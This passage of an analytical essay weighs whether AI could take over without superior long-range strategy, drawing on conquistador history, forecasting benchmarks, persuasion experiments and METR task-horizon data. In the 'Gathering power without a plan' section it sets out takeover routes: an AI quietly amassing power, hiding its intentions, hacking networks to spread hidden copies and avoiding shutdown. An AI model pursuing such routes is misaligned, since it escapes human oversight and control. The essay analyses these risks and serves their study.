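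### Three small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts essay, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looks for evidence in the history of conquest. He was responding to a view he had heard from other researchers, that an entity would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. On this view, it would have to begin as something like a major country, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

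Kokotajlo's essay describes three commanders who took control of regions far larger than their forces seemed to allow. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led small Spanish expeditions that defeated the Aztec and Inca empires. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean to give Portugal control of the region's trade with Europe. According to the essay, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies usually outnumbered him heavily, though he had more support from home than the two Spaniards did.

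Kokotajlo's cases are most useful for judging whether a conqueror can turn gains into further strength. One reader doubted this, because an army has to leave soldiers behind to hold captured territory and can't easily recruit the people it has just defeated. Kokotajlo replied that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army even while he was still fighting the Aztecs. Soon after his victory, Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring empires. Pizarro also relied on native troops, and local forces helped Afonso in many of his battles.

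This supports Kokotajlo's main point, that a conqueror doesn't need to hold most of the power in a region if it can direct other people's. But the same figures can also be read as a case of rivals combining against the strongest power, since the people who fought beside Cortés had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated. *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper by Gardiner, likewise treats the empire as a study in hegemony and defection. If AI were already the strongest power and people knew it, its position would be more like the Aztecs' than Cortés's.

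Readers also objected that European diseases explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that it hadn't enabled Europeans to take over Africa, Asia or the Middle East in the same way. This is a fair argument that disease wasn't necessary in every case, but it leaves only Afonso's conquest as clear evidence. His was also the most limited of the three, since he took ports rather than empires.

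Technology is another possible explanation. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* records forecasts of what further reading would show. Its author expected guns to have mattered less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, but was only 20% confident in that exact ranking. The author also expected that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war.

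None of these explanations requires the conquerors to have been more intelligent than the people they defeated. The conquerors had different equipment and, in the Americas, immunity to diseases that killed their opponents. The cases are therefore evidence about whether a small force with an advantage in some areas can win control, but much weaker evidence about whether superior intelligence would produce that advantage.

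Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, that he hadn't investigated the cases in detail, and that they may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed. But the historical record is biased. Gardiner points out that the Spaniards wrote notes, letters and memoirs that presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. The writers also wanted to look brave and clever, so their accounts are a poor source on how much their cleverness achieved.

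An even larger problem is that all three cases are successes. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Even Cortés came close to ruin in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed much of his Spanish force. In the gambler's ruin problem, a player who starts with 5 of the 100 units and has no edge still wins everything 5% of the time. If 60 such players tried, about three would succeed by luck, and someone who saw only those three might mistake them for brilliant strategists.

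Kokotajlo's cases can refute a general rule, such as the claim that a group always needs most of the power in a region before it can take control, because a few genuine exceptions are enough to disprove it. They can't show how often small forces win, because that would require a list of everyone who tried. Barak and Edelman's expectation that no single system will dominate isn't a rule of this kind, so the exceptions make it less certain without refuting it.

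Afonso's strategy took years to carry out, but anyone could have understood it, because controlling the ports meant controlling the trade. He could adjust to events after each battle, and each port he held made the rest of the plan easier. Barak and Edelman think people can already produce this kind of long-range strategy, so his case is weak evidence for strategies beyond human understanding. It does show that a plan can be ambitious and long-term without depending on detailed forecasts.

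### Battles won and wars lost

Other wars count against the idea that small wins add up. The historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, who edited a three-volume study of military effectiveness in the 1980s, concluded that armies can correct mistakes in tactics and operations, but that political and strategic mistakes last. The standard example is Germany, whose army fought extremely well in both world wars but lost both. In 1941, after two years of rapid victories, Germany invaded the Soviet Union and less than six months later declared war on the United States. By the end of that year, it was fighting an alliance with far greater resources, and skill on the battlefield could not make up the difference.

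Victories can fail to accumulate because they lead rivals to combine, as Germany's did, or because they use up the winner's strength. Antulio Echevarria of the US Army War College argues that Rommel wore down his men and equipment by constantly pushing them to their limits (summary republished by the Republic of Agora, 2022). A general who gains ground in each battle but can't replace his losses can grow weaker as he wins, just as a gambler loses money by playing more rounds if the fee for each round is larger than his edge.

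In another of the articles, the strategic theorist Colin Gray attributes the German air force's failure to defeat Britain in 1940 mainly to the quality of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, and less to the Germans' own mistakes, though he considers those serious. His account suggests that a very good force can still lose because its opponent is as good or better. The usual lesson, that bad strategy wastes good tactics, can obscure this by making defeat look avoidable.

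Barak and Edelman could use these cases to argue that strategy often outweighs short-term skill, so AI's advantage in short-term work wouldn't be decisive. Military Strategy Magazine's *Introduction*, an essay on what makes strategy mysterious, gives a reason why strategy and short-term skill might differ. It says that only strategy has to reach into the future, while politics and fighting happen largely in the present. If the difficulty of prediction is what limits strategy, a brilliant tactician might be no better at strategy than anyone else.

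But the German example also weakens the strong form of their argument. If extra skill were useless over long horizons, strategic blunders would mostly be bad luck. Fighting the Soviet Union and the United States at once was a foreseeable mistake, since the size of both countries' populations and industries was well known. A strategist who avoided such errors would have had a large advantage over the people actually in charge, without forecasting a single battle. How often human leaders make avoidable errors therefore matters at least as much to the dispute as how far ahead they can see.

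A side that corrects its errors quickly can also survive making them. Armies differ in how quickly they learn. In *Military Adaptation in War*, Murray looked for the features of military culture and procedure that had helped some forces adapt to combat while others struggled. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books on American mistakes in Iraq goes further and argues that the side that makes fewer mistakes and learns from them faster wins every war, which is surely too strong given how often the larger side wins. An AI that learned from each engagement within minutes would still have an advantage, as long as its goals in the war were sensible.

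War is a hard case for the reply because it has few decisive contests, very large stakes, and opponents who copy weapons and form alliances, all of which break the conditions. Financial trading fits them much better, with thousands of small bets a year and profits that a trader can immediately reinvest. An AI with a slight edge in both would probably get rich long before it could win a war. How much the money added to its power would depend on what it could buy.

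### Gathering power without a plan

Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay described two ways an AI with no special skill at long-range strategy might still take over. One reader imagined an AI that has a harmful long-term goal and plans about as well as a person. It accumulates money and influence without committing to a particular takeover plan. Harmless planners do the same, so this wouldn't necessarily alarm anyone. Once the AI has enough power, it acts decisively. The reader thought that even worse planning than a person's might be enough.

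The other reader described a quicker route, in which the AI uses its superior engineering skill to break into computer networks and spread hidden copies of itself. The reader considered this the point of no return, because later steps could use computing power that people couldn't take back. Each step is the kind of short-term task that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do better than people.

Barak's general answer to worries like these was that an AI that deceives people and seeks power, but plans no better than they do, is one more such actor in a world that already has them. This answers the first scenario well if the AI is also no better than its rivals at making money or winning contracts. The answer is weaker if the AI has an edge in each of those contests, because its gains could then compound in a way that an ordinary ambitious person's don't.

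The second scenario depends heavily on the AI never facing a ruinous loss. Suppose that each break-in has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, and that exposure leads people to shut it down. The AI would then have a 37% chance of surviving 100 break-ins and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. If the risk were 0.1% each time, its chance of surviving 500 would be 61%. The plausibility of this route therefore depends on the risk of exposure per break-in, which nobody knows. Exposure would also not be ruinous if other copies of the AI survived after one was discovered.

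An AI that gained power openly, for example by running successful companies, wouldn't risk the possibly fatal discovery of a secret plan. But its competitors could copy what it did or unite against it, and governments could break up its companies or limit what they own, as they have done with human monopolies. An AI might instead try to grow legally and conceal only its intentions. Its rivals would then see a very successful company and have no obvious reason to unite against it. Their main defence would be to copy it quickly, which would depend on how good their own AI was.

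## Whether people are near the limits of forecasting and persuasion

An AI can repeatedly beat its rivals by forecasting slightly better only if their forecasts leave room for improvement. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that good human forecasts leave very little room. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, including teams that use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

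"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI can far outperform people only at tasks where human weaknesses matter a great deal, such as chess, which rewards fast calculation. In the paper's view, few real tasks are like this, and where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. The paper also argues that most of the remaining error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit.

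Narayanan and Kapoor's claim goes further than Barak and Edelman's Claim 1, which is about long horizons. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI chief executive would have little advantage over people in predicting even next month's election.

### Is there a human level?

In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should fall exactly where human ability ends. Human ability has no single level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 will probably lose to the best in a city of a million. The best methods also keep changing. Alexander and his co-authors think an observer in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, one in 2010 at individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), and one in 2020 at teams of superforecasters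 working without special software.

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found the limit. But it can't show how much room is left, because records can keep falling by ever smaller amounts towards a fixed limit. Alexander and his co-authors concede that forecasting may have little room for improvement, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, gives an example in which people were stuck far below the limit. Human efforts to predict protein shapes levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. However, a given protein usually folds into much the same shape, whereas an election happens once and voters can change their minds until the last day. The example shows that people can level off well below the limit, but it doesn't show that they have done so in political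 forecasting.

### What a forecasting score can reveal

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

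If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says f, the average score is:

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first part is irreducible error, and the second is zero when the forecaster says exactly q. For an event with a 70% chance, the lowest possible average score is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22.

It is hard to tell whether a forecaster has reached the limit, because nobody can observe an event's true probability. Suppose she gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she predicts, and her score of 0.21 seems to be the best possible. But somebody who knew more might see that 50 of the events had a 95% chance and the other 50 had a 45% chance, and would average a better score, about 0.15. A forecaster who has missed a pattern can therefore have the same record as one who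 has reached the limit.

### Markets against simple rules

One way to look for a limit is to check whether very different methods all stop at about the same accuracy. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) did this by comparing prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, with polls and simple statistical models. The comparison covered more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films.

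Goel and colleagues' football model uses only the home team's usual chance of winning, which is 58%, and the two teams' records over their last 16 games. If the home team won 12 of those games and the visitors won 8, the model adds half the difference between their win rates (75% and 50%) to the 58%, which gives the home team a 70.5% chance. Although the model ignores factors such as injuries and the weather, its typical error in predicting the final points difference was about 13.7 points, compared with 13.3 for the Las Vegas betting market. The market was only 3% better, even though gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns, and that prediction may have rather severe limits.

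Alexander's 2026 essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that sport is a misleading test. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to make teams as equal as possible, because few people would watch a contest with a predictable winner. Any improvement in forecasting therefore looks small. A model that used only home advantage had an error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' identities and quality reduced this by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, which is substantial by comparison.

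The market's lead was 6% for films, but there the simple model's inputs already included how many screens would show each film and how many people had searched for it online, which was enough to distinguish a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster.

Alexander also compares football with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while professional forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.13 better. Geopolitical questions are evidently more predictable than football games, partly because many of them are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The larger figure therefore doesn't show how much more a better mind could learn about the hard ones.

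Evenly matched teams can't be the whole reason the markets beat the simple model by so little. Goel and colleagues repeated the test on games between a winning team and a losing team, where the result should be easier to predict, and the markets' lead was still only 0.3 to 0.5 points. They also cite work by the political scientists Erikson and Wlezien, who corrected opinion polls for a known bias and forecast elections better than a prediction market did.

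Still, these markets depended on human judgement, so their near tie with simple models could mean either that nothing more was knowable or that people didn't know how to find out more.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans. He makes three guesses at the highest achievable score on a rough scale based on Metaculus results. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scores 0 on this scale, professional forecasters score about 35, and perfect foresight would score about 100.

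- **56:** the best possible AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models.
- **65:** AI improves on Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improves on ordinary professionals.
- **85:** people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess. Chess programs can now give top players an advantage worth about 2.4 pawns and still compete with them, which Alexander rounds up to 3.

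To show what these scores mean, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. The AI's average forecast for that event would be 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the ceiling.

These average gains of 4 to 12 percentage points can come from much larger disagreements with the market about individual events. Suppose the market gives each of many events a 50% chance, and half of them happen. A well-calibrated AI gives half of the events a 64% chance and the rest a 36% chance. Of the events that happen, 64% are ones it gave a 64% chance and 36% are ones it gave a 36% chance, so its average forecast for them is about 54%, 4 points above the market's. Yet it would win 64% of its bets if it always backed the side it considered more likely.

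| Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce this average | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 64% |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 67% |
| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 74% |

Even with the lowest ceiling on forecasting accuracy, an AI's advantage could be very valuable to a trader who can make many small bets, as long as rivals don't have an equally good AI.

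The ceilings are very rough. Alexander calls his calculations napkin maths and says he increasingly relied on AI for them. The guess of 65, for example, assumes that Samotsvety scores 50, an estimate based on the team's own account of its record. A reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. Samotsvety's lead over the professionals would then be 5 points instead of 15, and the same method would give a ceiling of 45.

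Chess is also an odd guide to the limits of forecasting. It has no dice or hidden cards, so better play can remove all the error. The two sides disagree about how much of the error in political forecasting better thinking could remove.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by the middle of 2027. By July, Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems scored about 31 on the Metaculus scale and the top professionals about 36. The AI figure was an extrapolation that added nine months of expected progress to the score of ordinary models, to allow for software that helps a model search for evidence and organise its reasoning.

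ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from statistical series, such as economic data and share prices, and the rest come from prediction platforms. The platform questions often need more judgement because they concern unusual events, and superforecasters were still clearly ahead on these questions in spring 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave their Brier score as about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI.

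In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the platform questions. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters across both kinds of question. For Cassi's system, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. There could still be a difference in accuracy that the results don't reveal.

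Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute extrapolates from those forecasts to compare them with AI's answers to new questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

A different problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each platform question, so an entrant can do well just by copying it. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price. With so many entrants, a few dozen could seem to beat it by luck, but after correcting for this, Dominus found that none reliably had. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Their near tie may therefore reflect the price's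 accuracy more than either one's ability to forecast the events without it.

Another weakness of tests on past events is that an AI might find the answer online. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on already resolved questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results.

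Live tournaments avoid this problem. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

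The entrants weren't necessarily the best human forecasters, though, and the scoring may have favoured AI. Points went to the forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest, so a system that checks the news constantly could gain by reacting sooner, even if it couldn't predict any further ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster still thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

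*AI is Not Normal Technology* claimed that events were already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, because AI had overtaken the median member of the public and might catch up with superforecasters by mid-2027. This evidence was insufficient because the prediction is about trained people. The newer results are a more serious challenge, but we should also expect a tie if people are near the limit. AI would have to clearly outperform good human teams to refute the prediction. Alexander expects to find out within a year or two whether AI's forecasting levels off or keeps improving.

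### Forecasts over years and decades

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, so it can't show whether AI's advantage lasts over the years that a chief executive has to plan for. There is also little evidence about how well people forecast that far ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on lists of old predictions that look either prescient or foolish in hindsight.

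Over periods of less than a year, more skilled forecasters can predict considerably further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from ones that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The best evidence for longer periods comes from Philip Tetlock. In his earlier research on forecasts up to five years ahead, accuracy fell the further ahead people predicted, and experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation when predicting things such as economic indicators and changes of leader. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They had predicted which countries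 would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change and which countries would lose territory to a breakaway movement. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance of success.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
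| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Average rise in score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting borders. As forecasts extended further ahead, scores also worsened two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. How quickly accuracy declines and whether expertise helps therefore depend partly on the subject.

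A rising Brier score can also exaggerate the loss of foresight, because part of the rise comes from there being more change to predict. Only 1 of the 42 nuclear cases had changed after 5 years, compared with 5 after 25. A forecaster who knew these rates in advance and gave every country the same chance of changing would have scored about 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25.

Tetlock and colleagues used this rule as a baseline. The nuclear specialists had hardly any room to beat it at 5 years, because so little had changed, but they beat it by wide margins at both 10 and 25 years. Of the study's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that skill stops mattering after a few years.

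The result is fragile, however. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988, 4 of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists. All five nuclear changes came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the study asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The forecasters worked quickly, and a coarse scale led them to answer zero 65% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, but would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

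Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested rigorously whether the gap between AI and people widens or narrows over longer horizons. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another essay on Alexander's blog, notes that the 25-year study covers only people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years.

AI might do relatively worse at long-range forecasts because recent news, which it reads faster than anyone, is little help in predicting the distant future. But it might do relatively better because it can examine far more historical cases. It can also practice in a way people can't. Developers give a system a snapshot of old data, let it forecast what happened next, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. This could reduce the shortage of feedback that holds back human strategists. To practice 25-year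 forecasts, though, the AI would have to know nothing about the past 25 years, which is difficult because its training data contains so much about them.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, which these tournaments rarely test. For example, knowing that a company has a 30% chance of losing its largest customer is useful, but the chief executive mostly wants to know how cutting prices would change that chance.

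According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and expected it to improve gradually.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose companies usually cut prices when they are already losing customers. A forecaster could then correctly say that a company that cuts its prices is more likely to lose its largest customer, even though the cut itself helps to keep that customer. The planner needs to know what the cut causes, but history usually can't be rerun to find out. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see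 what difference it makes.

Human forecasters have also missed important trends. According to the essay, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. If they keep making the same mistake, some of their error must be reducible. But these misses are closely related, so they may amount to one large error rather than many. Some experts also don't think they show a problem with the forecasters' methods.

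### Persuasion in one conversation and over years

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, though they don't deny that it can change opinions. In some earlier tests, researchers only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, people could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly anyway.

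*AI is Not Normal Technology* responds by citing a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

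This is strong evidence that trained people aren't at the limit of persuasion. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because donors may not see giving to charity as against their interests, even though it costs them money. It is also compatible with Barak and Edelman's view, since they expected AI to surpass people at marketing.

An AI that can persuade someone in one conversation may not be able to influence them for years. To steer a government minister for ten years, for example, it would have to keep the minister's trust after some of its advice had turned out badly, while colleagues, journalists and other AI systems argued against it. But it would also have ten years to learn what the minister responds to, so a short experiment could overestimate or underestimate its long-term influence.

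*AI is Not Normal Technology* also points to cases outside the laboratory, including a man who died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Such cases are closer to the harm Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But they can't show how much a chatbot contributed, or whether a manipulative person would have had less effect.

An AI's long-term influence depends heavily on how long the effects of persuasion last. Suppose a conversation raises someone's support for a policy by 10 percentage points, and the effect halves every month. After a year, less than a hundredth of a point is left. But if the AI repeats the conversation every month, adding 10 points each time, the effect eventually rises to about 20 points after each conversation and falls to about 10 before the next. Influence over years would then depend less on how persuasive the AI is in any one conversation than on whether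 people keep talking to it and whether they also listen to someone who disagrees.

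## How AI performs on long tasks and in running a business

Competent AI forecasters are too new to have a record over several years, but AI's record on long tasks goes back further. Barak and Edelman expected AI to be weaker at long-term work, partly because the far future is unpredictable and partly because they thought developers would find it hard to train a system on tasks that take many steps.

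### Why long tasks are hard to train for

In reinforcement learning, an AI system gets a reward when it succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Suppose the reward comes only after a long series of steps, and each step carries a small risk of a dead end the system can't recover from. Barak and Edelman argue in their Claim 4 that the chance of getting a useful reward may then fall exponentially with the number of steps.

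With a 1% risk of failure per step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only 0.004% survive 1,000. At 1,000 steps, the system would need about 23,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. A chess program can make that many attempts because it can play millions of games against itself and return to any position to try a different move, but a company can't return to an earlier month to try a different price.

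Barak and Edelman also doubt that a system could make up for this by learning on the job. They estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. That would equal 500,000 years of the worker's reading, though they give the figure as 5 million years. They conclude that training will set many of a system's basic abilities before it starts work.

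Developers can reduce this obstacle, unlike chaos. If the risk of failure per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of steps that 37% of attempts survive rises from 100 to 1,000. A system can lower its risk by practising on shorter tasks until it succeeds at longer ones often enough to learn from them. Developers can also reward progress along the way, as OpenAI did when it trained its Dota 2 system.

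Rewarding progress works only if somebody can tell a good step from a bad one. The training argument therefore predicts that AI will keep getting better at long tasks that people or computers can check, but will improve much more slowly at work whose value nobody can judge for years.

### How long a task AI can complete

In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench. The agents did better with short time budgets, but people made better use of extra hours and were ahead with long ones. Barak and Edelman would expect this pattern, but the models tested are now about two years old.

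RE-Bench later became part of METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on RE-Bench and other tasks, then tested AI agents on the same tasks. It fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. The best models then, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

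METR (2026) repeated the measurements with more tasks and found faster progress, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values, which it took from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
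| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

An agent that completes 50% of twelve-hour tasks may reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour.

The ranges are wide, and METR's measurements become less reliable as horizons lengthen. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These measurements therefore can't show how well the newest models handle work that takes people weeks.

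Two reanalyses suggest that even the shorter horizons are approximate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long people need for each task. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But if the estimates were consistently off by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons themselves would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

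In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An early doubling of the time horizon may therefore represent less progress than a recent one.

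### Does failure become more likely as a task goes on?

AI's success rate may fall on longer tasks simply because they give it more chances to fail, rather than because they require some ability that it lacks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a much simpler model fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. This model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks.

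In this model, the 80% horizon is always about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

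People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human results mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

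Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The formula then gives these success rates for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon:

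| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The agent would do better on short tasks, while the person would succeed about three times as often on very long ones. Ord also notes that k changed little as models improved. If these estimates are right, better models have longer horizons, but their success rates still fall more than people's as tasks get longer.

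However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve of this kind can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is 50% for one-hour tasks and 41% for two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within each kind of task, but it appears to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because the long tasks that agents complete are almost all easy ones.

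METR found that among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao solves this with repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task will both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. In the example, both probabilities are 41%. If two successes on the short task are more common than one success on the long task, agents must be more likely to fail as a task goes on.

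This method suggests that in METR's original data, failure rates rise during a task for all five leading models, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves seemed to show. For METR's newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes, among other things, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which nobody can check with these data. Zhao thinks a clear answer requires experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

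### Long tasks without any chaos

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment of this kind. They began with the arithmetic that Barak and Edelman had used against long-horizon training, and drew a more optimistic conclusion from it. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete half the time is:

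ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

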